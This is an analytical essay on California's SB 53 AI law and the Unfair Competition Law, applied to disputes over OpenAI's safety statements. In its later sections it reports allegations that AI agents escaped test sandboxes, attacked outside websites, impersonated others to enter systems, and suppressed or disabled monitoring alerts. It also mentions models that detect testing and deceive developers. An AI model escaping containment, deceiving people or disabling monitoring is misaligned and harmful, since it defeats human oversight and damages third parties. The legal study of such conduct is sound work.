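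In an earlier case on the same question, a Washington Legal Foundation brief (2017) quoted the Supreme Court's remark that companies "can control what they have to disclose" by controlling what they say. Large frontier developers have less of this control, because they must summarize their risk assessments and the results whenever they release a new model. They still have it in podcasts, blog posts and conference talks. In the comments on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one reader worried that the ban would make companies quieter about catastrophic risk, and another replied that the required summaries limit that effect. The worry still applies to voluntary remarks, especially by a company whose honest view is alarming but hard to support with test results.

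### Opinions and forecasts

Much of what developers say about risk is opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court explained when an opinion can be false or misleading. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks.

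The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. A statement of opinion is false if the speaker does not hold the opinion, or if the statement contains an untrue claim of fact. For example, "I believe our televisions have the sharpest picture because we use a patented technology" is false if the company has no such technology.

A sincere opinion can also mislead if the speaker omits material facts about what it knew or how it investigated, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement, read fairly and in context. For example, a company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead if it has not consulted a lawyer. But an opinion does not mislead just because the speaker knew of one fact that pointed the other way, since reasonable people expect opinions to involve weighing evidence.

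These rules work well for statements about AI risk. For example, "We believe our safeguards are adequate" implies that somebody tested the safeguards. If nobody did, the statement is misleading even if the chief executive believes it. The statute in *Omnicare* expressly covered misleading omissions. SB 53 relies on the word "misleading" alone, but that word easily covers a half-true opinion.

Sincere but careless opinions are harder to classify. A developer could argue that, under *Omnicare*, such an opinion is not false, and is not misleading if the developer disclosed how little work lay behind it. The good-faith exception would then be irrelevant, because there would be no false or misleading statement to excuse. The Attorney General would answer that legislators protected only statements that were both honest and reasonable, so they must have meant the prohibition to cover unreasonable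 opinions. The developer's reading of the text seems better. The two readings differ little in practice, because developers rarely disclose that they barely investigated something.

In 1995, Congress created a safe harbor that protects many forecasts by publicly traded companies from private securities suits, for instance when the company identifies the statement as a forecast and attaches meaningful warnings. SB 53 has no such safe harbor, so a developer that predicts its next model will stay below a danger threshold has to rely on the general rules and the good-faith exception. A failed prediction alone would prove little. The Attorney General would need evidence that the developer had no reasonable basis for the prediction when making it.

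Some statements are too vague to test. Courts often dismiss general praise such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery, meaning talk that no reasonable person relies on. Technical language gets less protection. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a suit by investors against General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary Cruise, whose executives had called its cars both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy." In March 2025, a federal court in Michigan ruled that "Level 4" could support a claim because an engineering standard defines it, but that "fully driverless" could not, because reasonable investors would take it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. AI developers have few terms that are as settled as "Level 4." The nearest equivalents are probably the thresholds that a developer defines in its own framework.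 If the framework defines "high" biological capability, a claim that a model falls below "high" can be tested against that definition.

### Taking the good-faith exception apart

The exception covers a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. Good faith depends on what the developer actually believed, and the evidence for that is in emails, drafts and meeting notes. Reasonableness depends on what a careful developer with the same information would have said.

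A chief executive may sincerely repeat a claim that the company's biology team knows is wrong. SB 53 does not say whether a court should consider what the speaker believed or what the company as a whole knew. The reasonableness requirement makes this question less important than it would be in a fraud case. A chief executive who makes a confident claim about test results without asking the testers has probably not acted reasonably, whether or not the claim was made in good faith.

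SB 53's internal reporting rule could also make it harder for executives to plead ignorance if they received a report that contradicts a public claim. Large developers must let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report.

#### Who has to prove it?

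The developer probably has to prove that its statement falls under paragraph (2) of section 22757.12(e). California's Evidence Code generally puts the burden of proving a fact on the party whose claim or defense depends on it. California courts also usually require a party that relies on an exception to a statute to show that it qualifies, as the state's supreme court did in *Simpson Strong-Tie Co. v. Gore* (2010). Paragraph (2) looks like an exception because it exempts certain statements from a ban that would otherwise cover them.

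A developer could plausibly argue that the Attorney General must prove a statement was unreasonable or made in bad faith. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly committee wrote that the bill "clarifies" that a materially false or misleading statement does not include one made reasonably and in good faith, which would make bad faith or unreasonableness part of the violation. The developer would add that free-speech principles weigh against making speakers prove their innocence. But the committee also described the same change as "exempting" good-faith statements. The enacted wording is closer to that description, and courts give the enacted text more weight than a committee's summary.

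The standard of proof would most likely be the ordinary civil one, that a fact is more likely true than not, because the act sets a higher standard only in its retaliation rules.

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose a developer published a reassuring claim, the employee who wrote it has left, and no notes survive. Whichever side carries the burden, the developer or the Attorney General, would lose on the exception. A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that it would be "pretty hard" to disprove good faith and reasonableness in court. That worry is much weaker if developers have to prove them.

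#### What is reasonable when experts disagree?

Model testing leaves a lot of room for honest disagreement. Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly or withheld tools that a real attacker would have. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The Assembly committee noted that experts disagreed considerably about the risk that an AI will deceive its developer or escape control, partly because the body of evidence was small, though growing.

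The committee's example on biological weapons can be read in more than one way. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to explore whether they could help people without specialist training cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them. The committee took this as a sign that language models could lower the barriers to dangerous knowledge. A developer could reply that the exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it did not measure what the chatbots added. Either view seems reasonable, but a developer that knew of the exercise could not reasonably announce that there is no evidence of any kind pointing to a risk.

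Courts can therefore ask whether the developer claimed more certainty than its evidence supported, without deciding which experts are right. After a competent set of tests comes back negative, a developer can reasonably say "our tests found no sign of this ability," but it may not be reasonable to say "the model does not have this ability."

Developers will also point to industry practice, and a court would probably give it some weight because the act encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices. But following industry practice is not a complete defense in negligence law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios, even though most tugs had none. The same caution makes sense for frontier AI, where a handful of competing companies could all adopt the same convenient way of describing weak evidence.

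### Four invented statements

In each of these examples, the speaker is a large frontier developer, so the Attorney General could seek a penalty.

**"Our model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon."** The developer ran six tests before publishing this sentence. Four showed no benefit from the model. In the fifth, 5 of 16 novices using the model wrote a workable laboratory protocol, compared with 3 of 16 using only a search engine. In the sixth, outside biologists reported that the model corrected errors that would have stopped a beginner.

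The sentence concerns catastrophic risk, although the developer might argue that helping a beginner falls short of "expert-level assistance" and that the same corrections appear in textbooks. Those arguments would be stronger if the developer had claimed only that the model posed no catastrophic risk. Instead, it made an unqualified claim about what the model can do, and the sixth test contradicts that claim. The fifth test is weaker evidence for the Attorney General because a gap of two people could easily be chance, but it doesn't support "cannot" either.

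Materiality should be easy to show because the possible harm is large and many officials and customers would care. The developer's best defense is the total mix of information available to readers. If it published all six results on the same page, careful readers already had the truth. The author may also have believed in good faith that the four negative tests outweighed the other two. That could make "we think the added risk is small" reasonable, but "cannot help anyone" goes well beyond the evidence, so the statement is probably a breach.

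**"We released this model in full compliance with our framework."** The developer's framework requires a test by an outside laboratory before every release, but the laboratory never tested this model. The statement falls under the ban on false claims about framework compliance, and it is false unless the framework allows exceptions.

The developer would argue that the statement was not material, perhaps because the laboratory had tested an almost identical model three weeks earlier and another test would have added little. That argument is decent for a minor update but poor for a new model with new abilities. The Attorney General could reply that transparency reports must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, which is evidence that the legislature thought readers would care. The requirement doesn't settle materiality, since a required item can still be trivial in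 a particular case.

Honest belief is quite plausible here, because a compliance officer may have seen external testing marked as complete in the company's tracking software. Relying on that entry could be reasonable if the software was normally accurate and someone had checked the entry, but it would not be if staff routinely marked tests as complete when they had only booked them. Without a good explanation of that kind, this claim is the easiest of the four for the Attorney General to challenge successfully, since company records can disprove it.

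Suppose an interviewer asks an executive on stage whether the company's model could help terrorists build a weapon, and the executive replies, "Honestly, the risk is negligible." The question makes the reply a statement about catastrophic risk, which a general comment about "AI risk" might not be.

The remark is an opinion, and "negligible" has no agreed numerical meaning. Under *Omnicare*, the Attorney General could still challenge it by showing that the executive did not believe it or that it implied a basis that did not exist. The setting favors the developer, because the Court noted in *Omnicare* that investors expect more care in formal filings than in casual remarks, and a conference audience likewise expects less care. A judge might also call the remark puffery, or find it immaterial to listeners who could read a detailed system card.

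Without a damaging internal document, the Attorney General would likely lose this case. Suppose the executive had received a memo the week before that put the chance of a mass-casualty incident at 1 in 200 per year. Few people would call that negligible for an event that kills more than 50 people, so the executive's belief would be in serious doubt. If the memo instead recorded a split among the company's experts, with most of their estimates near zero, the remark would probably qualify for the exception.

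**"Our safeguards blocked 98% of attempts to obtain weapons information."** The system card, published in May, accurately reports this result from a March test. It omits an April test in which the same safeguards blocked 71% of attempts that used a newer method of attack.

The sentence is literally true, but it is a half-truth if readers would take 98% to reflect what the developer currently knows about how well the safeguards work, which seems likely for a document that accompanies a release. *Macquarie* does not protect the developer, because the developer chose to speak on the subject. The omission also looks material, because the share of attempts that got through rose from 2% to 29%.

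*TSC* contains a close parallel that should make the Attorney General cautious. The proxy statement reported that an investment bank had given a favorable opinion of the sale, citing a "substantial premium" for TSC's shareholders. It left out a later letter in which the bank valued the warrants to buy National's stock, which were part of the payment, at about $3.50 each when they were trading at $5.25. By the appeals court's calculation, the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%. The appeals court found the omission misleading as a matter of law. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the letter only explained the basis of the bank's original opinion and the premium could still be called substantial at earlier share prices. It left the judge or jury at trial to decide whether shareholders had been misled.

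The April test used a new method of attack, so it does more than explain the March test, and the Attorney General has a better case than TSC's shareholder did. The developer's reason for omitting it would still matter. If engineers had repaired the safeguards and measured 97% before release, the omission would have misled nobody about the released model. If the team thought the April test was faulty and wrote down why at the time, the exception might apply. It would not apply if an internal email read "use the March number, it looks better."

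### When the same statement also misleads investors

A false reassurance about AI risk can inflate a company's share price as well as mislead the public. One statement can therefore expose a company to liability under both an AI law and securities or consumer law, which Pao and his co-authors, partners at the law firm Cooley, call "dual misrepresentation risk." AI laws add to this exposure by requiring companies to create detailed records, which investors can later compare with executives' public statements.

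The Cruise case shows how the comparison works. In October 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. It had to tell federal and state regulators what had happened, and the full account became public only after California suspended its permit. As Pao and colleagues describe the March 2025 ruling, the court compared the regulatory record with the public statements and found the gaps between them enough to plead falsity and scienter, the state of mind that securities fraud requires. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether Cruise or General Motors had committed fraud.

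A frontier developer's confidential summary of internal-use risks could play the same role. If the developer warns in a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services that a model has evaded monitoring, and its chief executive tells investors that same month that its models are under complete control, the summary is evidence that the executive's claim was false and that the company knew it. The public cannot obtain the summary through a records request, but SB 53 does not expressly protect the developer's own copy from disclosure in a lawsuit. Pao and colleagues see a similar danger in a new Connecticut law that requires quarterly reports to officers and directors on employees' warnings about catastrophic risk. SB 53's quarterly rule could have much the same effect.

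Investors have to prove more than California's Attorney General does, but they can recover much more money.

| | Action under SB 53 | Investors' suit under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view of importance counts | Not stated | A reasonable investor's |
| State of mind | None to prove, subject to the good-faith exception | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| Reliance and loss | Not required | Required, though courts can presume reliance on the market price |
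| Who can sue | Attorney General | People who bought or sold the securities |
| Money at stake | Up to $1 million per violation | Investors' losses |

A 1% fall in the value of a $500 billion company is a $5 billion loss, 5,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Only investors who bought at the inflated price could recover, and only the part of their loss that the falsehood caused, but even a small fraction of $5 billion would exceed the state penalty. Rule 10b-5 also covers sales of shares in private companies, although large class actions are much more practical when shares trade on an exchange.

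The two kinds of case can have different outcomes on the same facts. A sincere but careless claim of framework compliance could breach SB 53 but fail as securities fraud, because carelessness is not scienter. A lie about how well a chatbot protects teenagers could defraud investors without concerning catastrophic risk. Where the claims overlap, investors whose private suit survives a motion to dismiss get access to internal documents, from which the Attorney General could learn of a violation that the state had no other way to find.

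So far there have been relatively few AI-related securities class actions. Pao and colleagues cite a Cornerstone Research count of 16 in 2025, up 7% from 2024 and 129% from 2023. Those figures cover AI claims of every kind, and few of the suits are likely to concern catastrophic risk.

The Cooley partners advise companies to write down the factual basis for each AI claim before making it. A developer that does so will have much of the evidence it needs for SB 53's good-faith exception. The partners also recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements and warn against words such as "all" and "fully," which make a general message testable.

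## What happened when OpenAI's safety statements were challenged in California?

OpenAI's safety statements were challenged twice under California's rules in 2026. In February, a watchdog group accused the company of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. In November, the state sued OpenAI over its public statements about testing and monitoring its models. No court appears to have ruled on either set of allegations.

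### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which classifies models by how dangerous their abilities are. OpenAI was in effect treating the model as able to facilitate significant cyber harm.

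The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

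OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report released with the model, the company wrote that a high cybersecurity rating triggers the extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long stretches. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

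Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, read the documents and wrote on X, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." In his view, OpenAI was blaming the wording to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before releasing the model.

The group also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had relied on proxy evaluations, which test abilities it thinks go along with long-range autonomy. Its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result, but the company acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

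The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### Did OpenAI break the duty to follow its framework?

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have and follow a framework for their frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that only three models had passed the threshold of 10^26 computing operations by May 2026. If GPT-5.3-Codex was below it, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not make the framework binding for this model. In its public reply, OpenAI relied on the framework's wording instead of this argument.

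SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework, but California has one for unclear contracts. Under section 1654 of the Civil Code, courts generally read a contract against the party that caused the uncertainty if other methods of interpretation do not resolve it. OpenAI wrote the framework alone, so this rule would favor the Midas Project's reading. But a framework is not a contract, and the Attorney General would be seeking a penalty. OpenAI would argue that a company deserves fair notice of what is forbidden and should not be penalized for choosing one of two reasonable readings.

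If courts mechanically ruled for the developer whenever its framework was unclear, developers would have a reason to write unclearly. Mechanically ruling against them would instead give them a reason to delete detailed commitments, which SB 53 mostly allows. A court could avoid both problems by asking how a careful reader would have understood the framework before the release, and how OpenAI's own staff had understood it. Minutes from 2025 that recorded discussion of an autonomy condition would help the company a great deal. Its defense would probably fail if an employee had complained in a January email that the required safeguards would not be ready in time.

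The safety report is weaker evidence for OpenAI because the company published it only when it released the model. If the report narrowed the conditions that trigger the safeguards, it arguably changed the framework materially, and OpenAI would have had 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. OpenAI avoided that duty by calling the statement a clarification, but it then has to defend its reading of the original text.

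If OpenAI's reading is right, its compliance depends on what the framework requires before staff can treat a model as lacking long-range autonomy. If the framework requires a judgement by the company's experts, a documented judgement is enough, even if it later proves mistaken. If it requires proof, proxy tests may not be enough. The Midas Project's point about benchmarks is a reason to examine the proxy tests closely, but it does not settle whether OpenAI complied, since a model can rank first on a benchmark and still fail at a long project.

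The good-faith exception does not apply to this duty, so an honest mistake would not be a defense. The penalty would be modest for a company of OpenAI's size. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, so the Attorney General would have to persuade a court to find at least two violations for the total to reach the "millions of dollars" that Nolan mentions as a possibility.

### Did OpenAI misstate its compliance?

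A case under paragraph (1)(B), the ban on materially false or misleading claims about framework compliance, looks harder to win on these facts.

The spokesperson's statement that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" is an opinion. If a court followed *Omnicare*, the Attorney General would have to show that OpenAI was not confident, or that it left out facts about the basis for its confidence that readers would have wanted. The spokesperson also said that the model "completed our full testing and governance process". Company records could disprove that claim because it is about past events, but it could be true on either reading of the framework. If the process included deciding whether the extra safeguards were necessary, and OpenAI decided they were not, it completed the process even if that decision was wrong.

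The safety report stated OpenAI's interpretation, so a careful reader could work out that the company had not treated the safeguards as mandatory, and why. That makes it hard to argue that the report misled anyone about compliance, but disclosing the interpretation is not a defense to the separate charge of not complying.

OpenAI's concession that its framework was ambiguous helps it under the good-faith exception to the false-statement duty, because a claim of compliance is more likely to be reasonable if the text supports more than one reading. The concession may hurt OpenAI under the duty to comply with its framework if a court reads unclear promises against the company that wrote them. An Attorney General with only the public documents would have a stronger case that OpenAI failed to follow its framework than that it lied about following it.

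Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He fairly describes the law as letting a developer choose and change its own plan, as long as the developer is honest about it.

### Why the July break-in was not a reportable incident

The second dispute arose from the July break-in at Hugging Face, which state officials decided OpenAI did not have to report under SB 53.

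KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons the incident fell outside the law's reporting duty. The duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The harm requirement is the main reason, since nobody was reported hurt. The exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests. It is part of the rule on models that deceive their developer, and it applies only to tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so a court might find that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have needed evidence that the models deceived OpenAI and that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

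Even if the law had required OpenAI to report the incident, the report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, not the public. As KQED points out, nobody in government could tell how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to mention it. Senator Wiener told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, though unfinished. By September, Pho was reporting that Wiener thought Newsom should have chosen the original, broader draft.

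The gap in the reporting rules also affects the bans on false statements, because if a developer has no duty to report an incident, the state may have no official account to check. The Attorney General had to rely on what OpenAI had chosen to tell the public and what his office could obtain by subpoena.

### What the state alleges in *People v. OpenAI*

On 4 August, other state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the break-in. They said the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws and asked it to preserve its records. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served an investigative subpoena on 30 September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*,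 2026).

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's for-profit arm, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims a party believes but has not yet proved.

#### The statements

In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with several related assurances:

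- that it conducted experimental testing under strict control and with constant oversight;
- that it monitored its models robustly;
- that it tested them in sandboxes, or isolated research environments, strong enough to keep them from breaking out and doing damage.

The state says none of this matched OpenAI's practice. It alleges that in the weeks before the July attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had left the test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and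 attacked websites* (2026).

These allegations vary in strength. A company that promises to monitor its models does not promise to catch every escape, so one missed incident would not prove that the promise was misleading. "Constant oversight" is a stronger claim, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI not knowing about an escape for several days. The outcome may depend largely on what the audience took "oversight" to mean. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions in prompts to restrain them. If customers pictured engineers watching the tests, and OpenAI mostly used software, the state would have a good argument that "constant oversight" misled them even if the software never stopped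 running.

The state also has to show that each assurance was misleading when OpenAI made it or while the company kept repeating it. Bonta relies partly on events after July. Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. That disclosure may reveal a weakness that had existed for months, but it does not by itself show that an assurance from, say, March was false.

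#### The incidents

California says in its complaint that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The state says the company had disclosed only 28 of these incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). That would leave at least 52 that the public had not heard about.

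The undisclosed incidents do not automatically amount to deception. If OpenAI presented the 28 as examples, it may simply have said nothing about the others, but the list was a half-truth if presented as a full account. The undisclosed incidents could also contradict OpenAI's general assurances about secure testing. This is probably the more useful argument for the state, because a customer who read about robust monitoring would have wanted to know about dozens of failures. A court would want to see a breakdown of the total, which could include anything from an agent reaching a website it should not have to a serious intrusion.

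#### The investigation

The state accuses OpenAI of thwarting its inquiry by refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knew of. OpenAI allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. Headwaters Wire quotes the allegation that the company "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena.

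This is an allegation of withholding information, which SB 53's bans do not cover unless a developer presents a partial answer about catastrophic risk as complete. In *Vinyas's Shortform* on LessWrong, Vinyas (2026) wrote that stonewalling would be "pretty damning" if the state proves it, because OpenAI had been publicly stressing the importance of transparency.

#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue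 to.

The point about other labs may persuade some of the public, but it is a weak legal defense to the deception claim, which concerns what OpenAI told people about its own practices. The defense would be stronger if OpenAI could show that customers already knew such failures were common. The reports published since July may help OpenAI when a court decides on penalties or whether an injunction is still necessary, but they don't affect whether an earlier statement was true.

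### Does the state rely on SB 53?

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. Vinyas lists three kinds of conduct that the state pleads as unfair competition: creating a public nuisance, deceptive acts and unfair acts. None is a breach of SB 53. The state requests the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation, not SB 53's $1 million.

When the California Attorney General's office sues directly under specialized statutes, it names them in the caption. In May 2026 it sued the former 23andMe, a genetic testing company, and the caption of its *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) lists the state's genetic-privacy and consumer-privacy laws next to the Unfair Competition Law.

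All this suggests that *People v. OpenAI* is not an action for SB 53's penalty, but SB 53 could still play a supporting role. The Unfair Competition Law treats violations of other statutes as unfair competition, so a plaintiff can use SB 53 in the body of a complaint, or in a later amendment, without naming it in the caption. The allegation about the Preparedness Framework would fit SB 53 well. If OpenAI's framework promised continuous monitoring of its frontier models and the company never built it, OpenAI would have breached SB 53's compliance duty regardless of what it had said in public.

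### What the Unfair Competition Law forbids

The Unfair Competition Law, in section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Each adjective is a separate ground for suing, which lawyers call a limb or prong.

Proving that a statement is "fraudulent" requires much less here than in an ordinary fraud case. The Attorney General must show that members of the public are likely to be deceived, meaning that a significant portion of the audience, acting reasonably, could be misled. He does not have to prove that the company knew its statement was false, that anyone relied on it or that anyone lost money. Bonta still alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and he has good reason to, because willfulness is one of the factors a judge must consider when setting the penalty.

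OpenAI may argue that its remarks about internal research were part of a public debate and not a business practice. The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. The court held that the statements could count as commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. A developer's claims about how it tests its models look similar, especially if the developer makes them to reassure companies deciding whether to buy.

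One part of the state's theory is much more novel. According to Vinyas, the state counts deception by the agents themselves, which impersonated others to get into outside systems, among OpenAI's fraudulent acts. The deceived party would often have been another company's computer, and it is doubtful that a computer is a member of the public. A court would also have to accept that an agent's deception, against its developer's wishes, is the developer's business practice. The state could not use this theory under SB 53, because that law's bans apply to statements that a developer makes.

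The "unfair" prong can cover conduct that is neither deceptive nor illegal. In consumer cases, some courts weigh the harm from a practice against its usefulness, while others require a link to a policy the legislature has declared. The state alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards to match. Under the second test, SB 53 could supply the declared policy even if OpenAI did not violate that law.

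### How $2,500 can exceed $1 million

The Unfair Competition Law's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but total penalties have often been large because courts can find a great many violations. The statute does not define a violation. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), which concerned door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, the California Supreme Court counted the people who heard the misrepresentations rather than the number of misrepresentations. A court of appeal later held that a newspaper advertisement involves at least one violation per publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it. In other cases, judges have counted the days a misleading practice continued.

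*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how large the penalties can be. The company had sold pelvic mesh implants with materials that played down the risk of complications. The trial judge counted more than 275,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law and set the penalty at $1,250 for each, about $344 million in total. The court of appeal upheld about $302 million of this. It struck out the penalties for conversations between sales representatives and doctors because the state had no evidence of what the representatives had said.

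The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53. Suppose OpenAI made 20 misleading statements about its sandboxes and 20,000 Californians read them. If the court counted each statement as a violation, each defendant could owe at most $50,000. If it counted each reader, the limit would be $50 million. SB 53 would allow up to $20 million for the same 20 statements if each was a separate violation. The Unfair Competition Law can therefore bring larger penalties than SB 53 for claims that reach many people, such as those on a product page, but not for a false sentence in a confidential filing that three officials read.

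Reader counts set only an upper limit on the penalty. The judge has to consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted and how much money the defendant has, and can choose a much lower rate. The state also has to prove how many readers there were. Server logs might show how many people opened a web page, but it is harder to show how many read the paragraph about monitoring.

### Borrowing SB 53 through the "unlawful" limb

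Under the "unlawful" limb of the Unfair Competition Law, a plaintiff can sue over a violation of another law as unfair competition, even if that other law doesn't give the plaintiff a right to sue. The remedies are those of the Unfair Competition Law.

The Attorney General could use this prong to seek an injunction, which SB 53's penalty section does not provide for. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can order a company to stop a practice and issue other orders needed to prevent it. A judge who found that a developer had misstated its compliance with its framework could bar the developer from repeating the claim and probably require a correction.

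A developer would object that the legislature chose SB 53's limits on purpose. In the leading case on this kind of objection, *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that the legislature has permitted. But the court distinguished between permitting conduct and merely not prohibiting it.

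That distinction affects whether the good-faith exception protects the developer. If the state sues under the "unlawful" limb, the exception applies, because a statement that qualifies for it does not violate SB 53's bans. Under the "fraudulent" limb, the developer would have to argue that the legislature meant to permit honest, reasonable mistakes about AI risk in every context. The state should win that argument, because the exception limits only SB 53's own bans and section 5 keeps the duties that other laws impose.

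### Why a prosecutor might prefer the older law

| | SB 53's bans on false statements | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Catastrophic risk, its management, or framework compliance | Any business practice |
| Test | Materially false or misleading | Likely to deceive the public |
| Honest, reasonable mistake | Excused | No express exception |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation |
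| Injunctions | Not in the penalty section | Yes |
| Who can be penalized | Large frontier developers | Any person or company |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers; others who lost money or property, but not for penalties |

The state's biggest advantage in *People v. OpenAI* is probably that the Unfair Competition Law does not require it to connect OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes to catastrophic risk. Bonta can argue simply that customers and the public believed OpenAI's testing was more secure than it was. Paragraph (1)(A) of SB 53 would require the connection to catastrophic risk, and the July break-in came nowhere near that scale of harm.

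The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state challenge older statements, because it has a four-year limitation period, while SB 53's bans only took effect in January 2026. It makes it easier to sue both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, because it covers any person. Under SB 53, the Foundation, which is a separate legal entity, could argue that it is not a frontier developer because it did not train the models.

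The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that judges, not juries, decide government suits under the Unfair Competition Law. Whether a developer facing SB 53's penalty could demand a jury is an open question. Prosecutors suing under section 17200 can draw on decades of rulings about deception and penalties, while under SB 53 they would have to litigate nearly every term for the first time.

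The state also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, because it endangers anyone who uses a connected computer. Under this claim, Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Because the claim concerns OpenAI's conduct, a win on it alone would clarify little about the law on false statements.

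By leaving SB 53 aside, the Attorney General gives up a claim that would not require him to show that anybody was likely to be deceived, because breaking a published framework is itself a violation of that law. A judgment under SB 53 would also have clarified for other developers what the compliance duty means, a question that the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute raised nine months earlier. If the complaint does not invoke SB 53, the law's wording could still be untested after a settlement or verdict.

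### Suits by other plaintiffs

Four days before the state sued, four nonprofits filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes the July attack as the start of a series of disclosures about models that acted without human control. Its examples include unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits seek an injunction and cannot claim civil penalties.

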